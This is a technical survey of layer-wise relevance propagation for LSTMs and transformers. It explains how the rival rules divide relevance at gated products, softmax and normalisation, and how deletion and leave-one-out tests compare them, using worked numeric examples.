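# Relevance propagation through recurrent and attention layers: why it is hard and what has been tried

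## How relevance is passed backward, and which layers it was designed for

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. The user picks one number that the network produced, such as its score for "wolf" on a photograph, and LRP divides that number among the pixels. It works backward through the network layer by layer, with one rule for each type of layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) set out the method for image classifiers, whose layers mostly compute weighted sums. Two architectures common in language processing also use other operations. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory along. A transformer, the design behind current language models, lets each token (a word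 or a piece of one) draw directly on other tokens. Both multiply signals together, and transformers also rescale signals and turn scores into proportions. It is much less obvious how to divide a number backward through these operations than through weighted sums, and the rules that researchers have proposed give different answers.

Such a division is called an attribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines it for a network with inputs x_1 to x_N and several output scores. For a chosen score, an attribution method assigns each input x_i a number R_i, its contribution to that score. In LRP, R_i is called relevance. Positive relevance means that the input counted in favour of the output, and negative relevance means that it counted against it. A word enters a network as a vector, its embedding,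 and the word's relevance is usually the sum of the relevances of that vector's coordinates.

### Sharing out a weighted sum

Neuron j in a feed-forward network multiplies each incoming activation a_i by a weight w_ij, adds up the products and a constant bias b_j, and applies a nonlinear function g to the total z_j. Common choices for g are ReLU, max(0, z), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh.

Relevance moves backward, from the output to the inputs. Bach and colleagues set the relevance of the output neuron equal to its output. Each neuron then splits its relevance into messages to the neurons that feed it, and a lower neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives. The main constraint, conservation, is that the messages leaving a neuron must add up to its relevance. If this holds for every neuron, every layer has the same total relevance, and the relevances of the inputs sum to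 the network's output.

Conservation fixes the total relevance but barely constrains how it is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues give a scheme for a linear classifier that conserves relevance exactly but assigns every input the same sign as the output, so no input can count as evidence against it. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two cruder examples, spreading the output evenly over all pixels and assigning all of it to the first pixel. Both conserve relevance without explaining anything. Any meaning the scores have must therefore come from the rule that splits each neuron's relevance.

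For weighted sums the standard choice is the epsilon rule. It pays each input in proportion to its term in the sum:

```
R_(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

z_ij = a_i · w_ij        z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j
```

Here R_(i←j) is the message from neuron j down to neuron i, and ε is a small positive number.

For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1, and no bias has terms 6 and −1, which sum to 5, and a ReLU leaves that sum unchanged. If this is the output neuron, its relevance is also 5. With ε negligible, the first input gets 6/5 of that relevance, which is 6, and the second gets −1/5, which is −1. The first share exceeds the whole output because the first input also offsets the second input's negative term. If the neuron were in a hidden layer and received a relevance of −5 from above, the shares would be −6 and 1. The second input's share would then be positive because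 it reduces the activation of a neuron that counts against the output.

If the neuron also has a bias of 1, the sum becomes 6. If the relevance is also 6, the inputs still get 6 and −1, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias, which has no layer below it to receive it. In general, the inputs together receive R_j · (1 − b_j/z_j), and the bias absorbs the rest. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that the input relevances add up to the output exactly only when all biases are zero, and that setting them to zero is a useful check on an implementation.

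The ε term also absorbs relevance. It is needed because the terms being summed can nearly cancel. If they were 6 and −5.9, their sum would be 0.1, and without ε their shares would be 60 and −59 times the neuron's relevance. A larger ε shrinks these shares but absorbs more relevance, and when ε is very large, almost none reaches the layer below.

The nonlinear function g follows the identity rule. Since g has one input and one output, the rule passes all the relevance from the output to the input, whatever the shape of g. Bach and colleagues justify this for tanh and ReLU, which are increasing functions with g(0) = 0. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which every LSTM gate uses, does not satisfy g(0) = 0, because it gives 0.5 when its input is zero. Part of its output therefore does not come from the input, but the identity rule still attributes that part to the input.

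How far do these two rules reach? Bach and colleagues state the condition as a formula: LRP applies directly to a layer of the form

```
x_j = g( Σ_i h_ij(x_i) )
```

where each input enters through a term of its own and the terms are then added. Fully connected layers and convolutions fit, and so does pooling by sums; max pooling fits as a limiting case. For stronger nonlinearities they suggest approximating the layer until it has this form.

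### Gradients and reference points

A much simpler attribution is Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. It looks like a different kind of method, since it needs no rules for layers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show how to rewrite it as one. Let a layer map activations x_i to y_j, and let f be the network's output. Define R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i and R(y_j) = y_j · ∂f/∂y_j. The chain rule gives ∂f/∂x_i as the sum over j of ∂y_j/∂x_i · ∂f/∂y_j. Multiply by x_i, replace ∂f/∂y_j by R(y_j)/y_j, and the result is

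```
R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (x_i / y_j) · R(y_j)
```

For a weighted sum, the derivative is the weight, so the formula becomes the epsilon rule with ε = 0. For an active ReLU, the factor in front of R(y_j) is 1, which gives the identity rule. The two methods therefore give the same result in a network of such layers. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reports this equivalence for piecewise linear activations.

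Epsilon-rule LRP and Gradient×Input give different results when activations are curved. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods are equal once g(z)/z replaces the derivative g′(z) at each nonlinearity in Gradient×Input. For tanh at z = 2, the derivative is about 0.07 and the ratio about 0.48, so LRP passes much more relevance back through a saturated neuron. For the sigmoid, the ratio grows without limit as z approaches zero. In their experiments, epsilon-rule LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and the scores were concentrated on a few features.

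The rewritten formula can be applied to any differentiable layer, including layers for which nobody has designed a rule, to check whether relevance is conserved. For a product y = a·b, it gives each factor the full incoming relevance, so the total is twice what arrived. Ali and colleagues ran the same check on transformers and found that relevance is not conserved in the attention heads and the normalisation layers.

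Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition in an attempt to derive propagation rules, which LRP had simply posited. The method treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below it, picks a root point where that function is zero, and expands the function around it to first order. Each first-order term is the share of one input. Expanding each neuron separately is far easier than expanding the whole network at once. The choice of root point determines the rule. For the earlier neuron, with inputs (2, 1) and output 5, the nearest root point is (0.5, 1.5), which gives shares of 4.5 and 0.5. Lowering only the input with the positive weight leads to the root point (1/3, 1) and shares of 5 and 0. The origin gives 6 and −1, the same shares as the epsilon rule, and all three pairs add up to 5.

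Montavon and colleagues choose reference points according to the range of values the inputs can take. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this is not enough to determine an explanation. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the reference point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that if the reference points stay fixed within a region, the method reduces to essentially Gradient×Input. If the points move with the input, the result also depends on how they move, and a suitable choice of points can justify any explanation. They also computed reference points for 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network, and every rule they tried put some of the points outside the input's region. An untrained network like this one is enough for a counterexample, but it provides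 little evidence about how bad the heatmaps of real models are. The theoretical result matters more here because several rules for LSTMs and transformers come with a deep Taylor derivation, which shows which reference point yields the rule but not whether that point was the right choice.

### What an LSTM cell and an attention head compute

At each step t an LSTM takes the current input vector x_t and its own previous output h_(t−1), and computes

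```
z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_(t−1) + b_z)     new content
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i)        input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f)        forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t−1) + b_o)        output gate
c_t = i_t ⊙ z_t + f_t ⊙ c_(t−1)             memory
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                       output
```

Each W and U is a weight matrix, each b is a bias, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A gate takes values between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the other factor, called the signal, gets through. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate stays near 0, the memory remains almost unchanged for many steps.

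In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) sort these operations into linear mappings, gated interactions and accumulation. The epsilon rule covers the linear mappings, which are the sums inside the brackets. It also covers the addition in the memory line if each of the two products there is treated as a single term. That leaves the three products themselves, which are awkward because x_t and h_(t−1) feed both factors, so the same word supplies content and helps decide how much content gets in.

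An attention head in a transformer builds a new vector y_j for token j out of the vectors x_i of all the tokens it can attend to:

```
q_j = W_Q x_j      k_i = W_K x_i      v_i = W_V x_i
s_ij = (q_j · k_i) / √d
p_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_mj)
y_j = Σ_i p_ij v_i
```

The vectors q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the length of a key. The third line is the softmax, which turns the scores for token j into positive attention weights p_ij that sum to 1. A token can influence y_j through the value path, by supplying the content that the head copies, and through the query-key path, by taking part in the comparison that determines where the head copies from. One group of methods treats the p_ij as constants, so that the last line becomes a weighted sum and the epsilon rule applies.

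Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each coordinate and divides by the standard deviation: y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + δ). The small constant δ prevents division by zero.

| Operation | Where it occurs | What the epsilon and identity rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Gate times signal | Three times in each LSTM step | Whether the gate gets any relevance, and how much |
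| Attention weight times value | Last line of the attention head | Whether relevance goes to the weight as well as to the content |
| Query times key | Attention scores | How to split relevance between the two tokens compared |
| Softmax | Attention weights | Every weight depends on every score, and all weights are positive even when all scores are zero |
| Normalisation | Around each transformer block | The divisor depends on the same numbers that it divides |

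This problem had already come up in image networks with local renormalisation layers, which divide a neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with the squared activations of its neighbours. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) states that LRP as first formulated does not cover product-type nonlinearities, and compares two workarounds. One ignores the divisor and passes all relevance to the neuron in the numerator. The other uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which also sends relevance, often with the opposite sign, to the neighbours that suppressed that neuron.

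DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes, has the same difficulty as LRP. It also passes scores backward, but it explains the difference between the output and the output on a chosen reference input. For a function of one variable, its multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, so a saturated neuron still transmits a score. *Not Just a Black Box*, the earlier preprint on DeepLIFT, presented this as a way to handle the gated memory units of recurrent networks, but the 2017 paper listed recurrent networks as an open question.

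Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with products using the function ReLU(x_1 − 1) · ReLU(x_2). Its output is 0 at the reference, where both inputs are zero, and 4 when x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 2. DeepLIFT's scores should sum to this change of 4, but with ordinary derivatives at the product it gives 4 to each input, for a total of 8. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object that methods that conserve relevance should not use ordinary derivatives at a product, and that the results of Ancona and colleagues on recurrent networks are therefore inconclusive. The objection is fair, but it implies that products need their own rule.

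### Two ways to test the scores by removing inputs

Nobody knows the true relevance of a pixel or a word in a trained network, so most comparisons of rules rely on removing inputs. The deletion test removes the most relevant inputs first and records how the output falls, which should be steeply if the attribution is good. Binder and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours one after another and used the area under the resulting curve as the score, with a lower score being better. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) adds a test that removes the least relevant regions first, in which case the output should stay high through many removals. The area between the two curves measures the quality of the heatmap. For text, the experimenter deletes words or sets their embeddings to zero.

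On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the Taylor treatment of the renormalisation layers lowered the area from 37.10 to 35.47 when the other layers used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01. On the larger ImageNet collection, it lowered the area by 35.84 with ε = 1 but raised it by 8.47 with ε = 100. Whether the Taylor treatment helped therefore depended on the value of ε in the other layers. A deletion score measures the combined effect of all the rules, so the contribution of any one rule is hard to isolate.

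The test has other limits. It uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every relevance by ten leaves the curve unchanged. It also feeds the network inputs unlike anything in its training data, which may cause part of the curve's fall. The choice of replacement matters for the same reason.

The leave-one-out score, also known as occlusion, is the change in the output when a single input is set to zero, f(x) − f(x with x_i set to zero). It needs no propagation rule and measures the effect of that one intervention exactly. It is slow, since a sentence of T words takes T further runs of the network, and it misses redundancy. Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. With both inputs at 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, although together they produce the whole output.

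For a product, leave-one-out scores err in the other direction, summing to more than the output. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4 to give 2. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, so each factor has a leave-one-out score of 2. The scores sum to 4, but conservation allows only 2, and the scores don't show how to divide that 2 between the gate and the signal.

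## Dividing relevance between two multiplied signals

The epsilon rule works because each input to a weighted sum has its own term, whereas a product has no separate term for each factor. When a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the entire result of 2 depends on both factors. Arras and colleagues attribute the difficulty of LSTM gates to this lack of a summing structure. The two products in an attention head pose the same problem.

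### The rules applied to 0.5 × 4

Gradient×Input and leave-one-out both count a product twice. When the output is 2, they assign 2 to the gate and 2 to the signal. They agree because a product is linear in each factor, so multiplying the derivative by the factor's value gives exactly the change in output from setting that factor to zero. With N factors, both methods assign the whole output to every factor.

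The epsilon rule also doubles relevance if it is used to assign relevance to both factors of a product. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *AttnLRP* for the matrix product of attention weights and values. They apply the rule once with the values as fixed coefficients, to assign relevance to the weights, and once with the weights fixed, to assign relevance to the values, and each pass distributes all the incoming relevance.

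The signal-take-all rule gives 0 to the gate and 2 to the signal. Arras and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the gate is meant to control the flow of information rather than be information. The rule is easy to program. In their later paper on transformers, Arras and colleagues show that it equals Gradient×Input with the gate detached, so that the software treats the gate as a constant when it computes derivatives. The rule also did far better than the other conserving rules in word-deletion tests on LSTMs.

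Signal-take-all, however, requires choosing which factor is the signal. The choice is obvious for a forget gate and a memory, but not for a query and a key, which have matching roles. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) rejects signal-take-all because its network for brain scans multiplies two branches to compute an attention weight, and both branches help determine that weight.

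For a gate of 0.5, a signal of 4 and a relevance of 2, the equal-split rule gives each factor 1. The proportional rule divides the relevance in proportion to the factors' values, so the gate gets 0.5/4.5 of it, about 0.22, and the signal gets about 1.78. This rule resembles the epsilon rule, except that the network never computes the sum 4.5. The denominator can also come close to zero, which makes the shares very large. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.51, the product is −0.255 and the shares are 12.75 and about −13. A variant that uses absolute values avoids this problem.

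| Rule | Gate and signal, 0.5 × 4 = 2 | Total | Gate and signal, 0.5 × (−0.51) = −0.255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 2 and 2 | 4 | −0.255 and −0.255 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 and 2 | 4 | −0.255 and −0.255 |
| Signal-take-all | 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 and −0.255 |
| Equal split | 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.128 and −0.128 |
| Proportional | 0.22 and 1.78 | 2 | 12.75 and −13.0 |
| Proportional, absolute values | 0.22 and 1.78 | 2 | −0.126 and −0.129 |

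The proportional rule gives even stranger results in the LSTM literature, because there it takes its ratio from the totals that enter the sigmoid and the tanh. A gate of 0.5 has a total of 0 and therefore gets no relevance. If a nearly closed gate has a total of −2.2 and the signal has a total of 2, the gate is about 0.1, the signal is about 0.96, and their product is about 0.096. Dividing the product between them, the rule gives the gate 1.06 and the signal −0.96, so the gate gets a large positive score even though it blocked almost all of the signal. Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 in the denominator to keep this rule numerically stable, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. *GAMER-MRIL* computes the ratio from the absolute values of the two multiplied numbers instead, because the totals have no upper bound.

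Under that repair, the shares depend on the units of the gate and the signal. Doubling the gate and halving the signal leaves the product at 2, but it changes the gate's share from 0.22 to 0.67 and the signal's from 1.78 to 1.33. This rescaling does not change the shares under equal split or signal-take-all.

### Where the equal split comes from

AttnLRP, the transformer method of Achtibat and colleagues, splits relevance equally at every matrix product inside attention. They prove the rule in two ways for a product of N factors, each of which gets 1/N of the relevance.

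One proof of the equal split uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The method adds the factors one at a time, counts missing factors as zero, and credits each factor with the change in the product when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. If a gate of 0.5 is added before a signal of 4, the product stays at 0 until the signal is added, so the signal gets credit for the full 2. In the other order the gate gets the full 2, so each averages 1. With N factors, only the last one added changes the product, and each factor is last in 1/N of the orders, so each gets 1/N of the product.

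The other proof expands the product to first order around the actual input. This gives two linear terms of 2 each and a constant of −2, which add up to the product's value of 2. Splitting the constant evenly between the factors leaves each with 1. Dropping the constant and scaling the two linear terms down to a total of 2 gives the same result.

A Taylor expansion can also produce the rival rule, signal-take-all. Arras and colleagues expand around the nearest point at which the product is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so that point keeps the gate as it is and sets the signal to 0. The gate's term then vanishes, since the derivative with respect to the gate equals the signal, which is 0 there. The signal's term is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the signal receives all the relevance. Expanding around the origin gives neither rule, because both first-order terms vanish and only a second-order term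 containing both factors remains. Sixt and Landgraf's complaint about deep Taylor decomposition, that the reference point determines the result, applies here too.

The Shapley proof depends on a baseline that can be chosen freely. Setting an absent factor to zero assumes that a gate without information is closed. But a sigmoid gate with a total input of zero outputs 0.5, and attention over N tokens with equal scores gives each a weight of 1/N. Achtibat and colleagues rely on this 1/N weight to derive their softmax rule, but they use a zero baseline for the product that follows the softmax.

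The effect is easy to compute. Let the gate be 0.9 and the signal 4, for an output of 3.6. A zero baseline gives 1.8 to each. With a baseline of 0.5 for the gate and 0 for the signal, a gate that arrives first changes nothing. If it arrives second, the signal has already brought 2 and the gate adds 1.6. The averages are 0.8 for the gate and 2.8 for the signal. For any gate g with baseline g₀ and signal s with baseline 0, the shares are

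```
gate:    (g − g₀) · s / 2
signal:  (g + g₀) · s / 2
```

Setting g₀ = 0 (a closed gate) gives the equal split, and setting g₀ = g (the gate's actual value) gives signal-take-all. The two rules therefore disagree about what value the gate would otherwise have had. I expect the answer to differ between an LSTM whose forget gate is usually near 1 and an attention head that picks one token out of a thousand, and neither proof determines it.

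In a matrix product, AttnLRP combines the equal split with the epsilon rule. Suppose a head gives weights 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens whose values in some coordinate are 4 and −4. The output is 3 − 1 = 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, the epsilon rule assigns 3 and −1 to the two terms. The equal split then gives 1.5 each to the first token's weight and value, and −0.5 each to the second token's. Under signal-take-all, the values would get the full 3 and −1.

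### Shares that depend on the brackets

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes repeated halving because the result depends on how a program groups its multiplications. For example, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 can be computed in two ways. If a program computes (2 × 3) × 4, halving gives 12 to the factor 4 and 12 to the product 2 × 3, which is then halved again, so 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both programs compute the same function, with the same gradients and the same leave-one-out scores, which are 24 for every factor.

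This breaks implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Earlier work found that LRP can violate this requirement when equivalent networks arrange their ReLUs differently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, LRP is invariant only when its standard rules are applied to particular families of architectures, and custom rules can break the invariance.

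The N-factor rule of Achtibat and colleagues would give 8 to each number if it were applied to all three at once. When software applies it to two factors at a time, the shares depend on how the numbers are grouped. The proportional rule has the same defect, with shares of 5.76, 8.64 and 9.6 for one grouping and about 3.43, 8.82 and 11.76 for the other. Signal-take-all avoids this as long as the same factor is treated as the signal throughout.

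Dividing relevance is harder when one input appears twice, as happens whenever a word feeds both a gate and its signal. In x₁ · x₂ · x₂, halving gives x₂ half of the output if the program squares x₂ first, and three quarters if it starts with x₁ · x₂. Methods that ignore the program's structure also disagree. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show that Shapley values give x₂ half of this term. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two, gives x₂ two thirds.

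Linear attention, which has no softmax, allows this regrouping in a real architecture. A program can multiply queries by keys and then by values, or keys by values and then by queries. With halving, switching from the first order to the second reduces the values' share of the relevance from a half to a quarter and raises the queries' share from a quarter to a half.

You and colleagues built both versions as small networks with the same weights and trained them on handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. Each network read an image as a sequence of 196 pixels and reached 85% accuracy. They correlated the two versions' relevance maps with each other and with leave-one-out scores, obtained by setting one pixel at a time to zero.

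| Method | Correlation between the two networks | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 for both |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

The 0.79 confirms that the bracketing problem persists in a trained network. The other column is harder to interpret. Integrated Gradients passes the invariance test perfectly but still tends to rank pixels in the opposite order from leave-one-out, so invariance does not guarantee that the two agree. Bracketing also cannot be the main reason for AttnLRP's near-zero correlations, since neither grouping does noticeably better than the other.

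It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary transformers. In these models, a softmax between the two products prevents them from being regrouped. You et al. say only that standard attention may also violate invariance, and their tests on the language model BERT concern a different source of error, the softmax rule.

They suggest treating a larger block of attention as one unit with a single rule. The idea is modelled on a known fix for image networks, where merging batch normalisation into the neighbouring convolution removes a similar dependence on implementation. They did not write down or test such a rule. It would also have to specify how much relevance queries, keys and values should each receive, a question that halving leaves unanswered.

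Software has meanwhile moved toward defining propagation rules for smaller units. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, define rules for 47 elementary tensor operations and apply them along the computation graph that the deep-learning library already records. Their rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 graph nodes in 15 architectures, with no model-specific code, and on a vision transformer the scores did as well as those of a specialised implementation. If the rule for products halves relevance, however, the scores can depend on how the programmer bracketed a product of three or more factors, because the graph records that bracketing.

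### Crediting pairs of inputs

Another approach is to assign relevance to the pair of multiplied signals instead of dividing it between them. In 0.5 × 4 = 2, the gate and signal can together receive the whole 2, which conserves relevance without having to decide each one's share. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) does this for networks that compare two inputs. Such a network turns each input into a vector of h features and uses the dot product of the two vectors as the similarity score. The paper's method, BiLRP, assigns relevance to pairs made up of one part from each input.

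The method is based on expanding the similarity score around the origin, where the first-order terms vanish and only joint terms remain. It distributes the relevance of each pair of neurons to pairs in the layer below, in proportion to the product of the contributions from the two neurons in each lower pair. For ReLU networks without biases, the pair scores add up exactly to the similarity score.

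Storing a score for every pair of neurons would be impossible in a large network, but the calculation can be split into ordinary LRP runs, one for each of the h features on each input. For each feature, multiplying every score from one input by every score from the other gives a table, and the sum of the h tables gives the final pair scores. This reduces the work per layer from the square of the number of neurons to the number of neurons times 2h.

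The number of LRP runs can still be large. For the image network VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues used a random projection to reduce the features to 100, which leaves 200 LRP runs for one comparison. Two images of 128 × 128 pixels also have about 268 million pixel pairs, so Eberle and colleagues pooled the result over 8 × 8 blocks, leaving about 65,000 pairs of blocks. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) also pools pixels into patches, and omits pairs with scores near zero from its visualizations.

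Pair scores have the advantage that they can be checked on some tasks where the right answer is known. Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so the correct explanation was the matching pairs. BiLRP came closer to this explanation than three simpler methods, provided it gave some extra weight to positive contributions. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) reports a similar test on transformers, using a task where only identical nouns should interact. BiLRP again identified the relevant pairs.

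However, BiLRP handles only the last product. Each of its LRP runs still passes through the attention layers inside the network, where it requires one of the single-input rules. Extending the idea to those layers would multiply the number of terms. One layer of linear attention involves a query, a key and a value, so it requires triples, and two stacked layers produce terms with nine factors.

Baniecki and colleagues keep the single-input scores and use Shapley values to measure how much each score depends on each of the other inputs, which they mask in all combinations. For 0.5 × 4, signal-take-all gives the signal a relevance of 2 when the gate is present and 0 when the gate is set to zero. The gate's influence on the signal's relevance is therefore 2, even though the rule gives the gate itself a relevance of 0.

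Baniecki and colleagues applied the method to AttnLRP scores for the language model Gemma 3. For a prompt about a vegan recipe, AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the second-order scores added the pair "honey" and "butter". An exact calculation requires every combination of masked tokens, about 524,000 for a 19-token prompt, so longer prompts require sampling. They describe their language-model results as a qualitative showcase on a few prompts, and they did not run deletion tests on the pairs.

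## Sending relevance past the gates of an LSTM

Every product in an LSTM has one factor that a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1, so it is clear which factor is the gate. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) used this to extend LRP to recurrent networks in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They applied signal-take-all at the products and kept the epsilon and identity rules elsewhere. Several later studies adopted this scheme.

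### One step backward through the cell

In an example LSTM with a single memory cell, the old memory c_(t−1) is 1.8 and the forget gate is 0.9, so 1.62 remains. The new content z_t is 0.76 and the input gate is 0.5, which adds 0.38. The new memory c_t is therefore 2. The output h_t has a relevance of 10, which moves backward in five steps.

1. The output is the output gate times tanh(c_t). The gate gets nothing, and the identity rule carries the full 10 through the tanh to c_t.
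2. The memory is a sum of two terms, 1.62 and 0.38. The epsilon rule gives them 8.1 and 1.9.
3. Each term is a product. The forget gate gets nothing and the old memory gets 8.1. The input gate gets nothing and the new content gets 1.9.
4. The new content is the tanh of a sum. Suppose the current word contributes 1.5 to that sum and the previous output h_(t−1) contributes −0.5. The epsilon rule gives the word 2.85 and the previous output −0.95.
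5. The previous output passes its −0.95 to the old memory, again skipping the output gate. The old memory now has 8.1 − 0.95 = 7.15.

The word receives 2.85 of the relevance, and the remaining 7.15 passes to the previous time step. The two add up to 10, but in a real network the biases and the stabiliser would absorb some of the relevance. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, writes the same recursion for whole vectors by treating each gate as part of the activation function.

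The gates receive no relevance, but their values still affect the result. If the input gate were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the new content would add only 0.038 to the memory, and the word's share would fall from 2.85 to about 0.34. Arras and colleagues point out that the forward pass has already determined how much of the signal is kept, and the relevance arriving from above reflects this. The rule does, however, leave out the word's contribution to setting the input gate.

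### Two arguments for giving the gates nothing

Training adjusts the weights of an LSTM's gates and signals to reduce the same error, and it does not prevent the network from encoding content in a gate. The argument that gates are only meant to control information is based on what the LSTM's designers intended.

The deep Taylor argument, which expands the product around a signal of zero, is only approximate in a standard LSTM. Arras and colleagues model the relevance of a product as

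```
R = σ(a_g) · tanh(a_s) · c
```

where a_g and a_s are the totals that enter the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh, and c is a constant.

The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the signal's first-order term is σ(a_g) · a_s · c, whereas the relevance to be distributed contains tanh(a_s) instead of a_s. The two nearly agree at a_s = 0.2, but at a_s = 2, tanh(a_s) is about 0.96, so the first-order term is about twice the relevance to be distributed. Signal-take-all gives the signal exactly the incoming relevance despite this mismatch. The first-order term would be exact if the network used the identity function or a ReLU in place of tanh.

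### Contextual decomposition, a rival that splits the gates too

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) proposed contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs that never has to divide a product between gate and signal. It starts from a chosen word or phrase and works forward through the sentence. At each step it splits the memory and the output into β, which comes from the phrase alone, and γ, which involves anything else. After the last step, the output layer's weights turn β into the phrase's score.

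At a product, the method first divides each factor among its sources. Suppose a gate of 0.5 consists of 0.3 from the phrase and 0.2 from the rest of the sentence, and a signal of 4 consists of 3 from the phrase and 1 from the rest. Multiplying out gives

```
(0.3 + 0.2) · (3 + 1) = 0.9 + 0.2 + (0.3 + 0.6)
                        phrase  rest   mixed terms
```

The phrase gets 0.9, and the mixed terms go to γ together with the 0.2. A phrase therefore gets credit for opening a gate to its own content, but not for opening it to the content of other words. Under signal-take-all, the phrase would get 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, because the whole gate applies to its share of the signal, regardless of which words opened it. Biases follow a separate convention, in which a phrase term times a bias counts for the phrase and a bias times a bias counts for the rest.

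Dividing a gate or a signal among its sources means splitting a sigmoid or a tanh. Murdoch and colleagues do this by averaging each term's contribution over the orders in which the terms can be added, much as a Shapley value does. For tanh(2 − 1), which is about 0.76, this assigns 1.24 to the 2 and −0.48 to the −1, whereas the epsilon and identity rules would assign 1.52 and −0.76. They could have split the output gate in the same way, but doing so did not improve their results, so they left it whole, and their method agrees with signal-take-all at that gate.

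Contextual decomposition was tested on phrases whose sentiment differs from the surrounding text. In "used to be my favorite", only contextual decomposition scored "favorite" as positive; four other methods scored it as neutral or negative. Another test used film reviews in which between one and two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole, and measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, a gradient method 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. For single words, contextual decomposition's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients of a logistic regression, against 0.72 for Integrated Gradients. On Yelp reviews, an older method for LSTMs had a slightly higher correlation than contextual decomposition, at 0.56 against 0.52.

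Arras and colleagues object to these benchmarks because a logistic regression on word counts ignores word order and the phrase labels ignore the rest of the sentence, whereas an LSTM can use both. The objection has merit because, although the results show that contextual decomposition recovers the sentiment of a phrase read by itself, a network that has just read "used to be" need not treat "favorite" as positive.

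The method is also an approximation. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which uses it to build a measure of how strongly words interact, notes that the decomposition cannot give a word's exact effect on the prediction and can also make errors in dividing credit between the phrase and its interactions. The method is also slower than LRP because scoring every word in a sentence takes one run per word.

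### Deleting words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues first tested signal-take-all on a bidirectional LSTM, which processes each sentence forward and backward. An earlier team had trained it to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The researchers used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. From sentences that the network classified correctly, they deleted up to five words in descending order of relevance, which should lower its accuracy. From misclassified sentences, they deleted words in ascending order of relevance, starting with those that counted most against the true class, which should raise its accuracy.

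This first comparison tested LRP only against squared gradients and random deletion, and LRP beat both. On the misclassified sentences, squared gradients did worse than random deletion. The test depended on finding words that misled the network, but squares are never negative, so the lowest scores went to words such as "of" and "that", which made little difference to the network.

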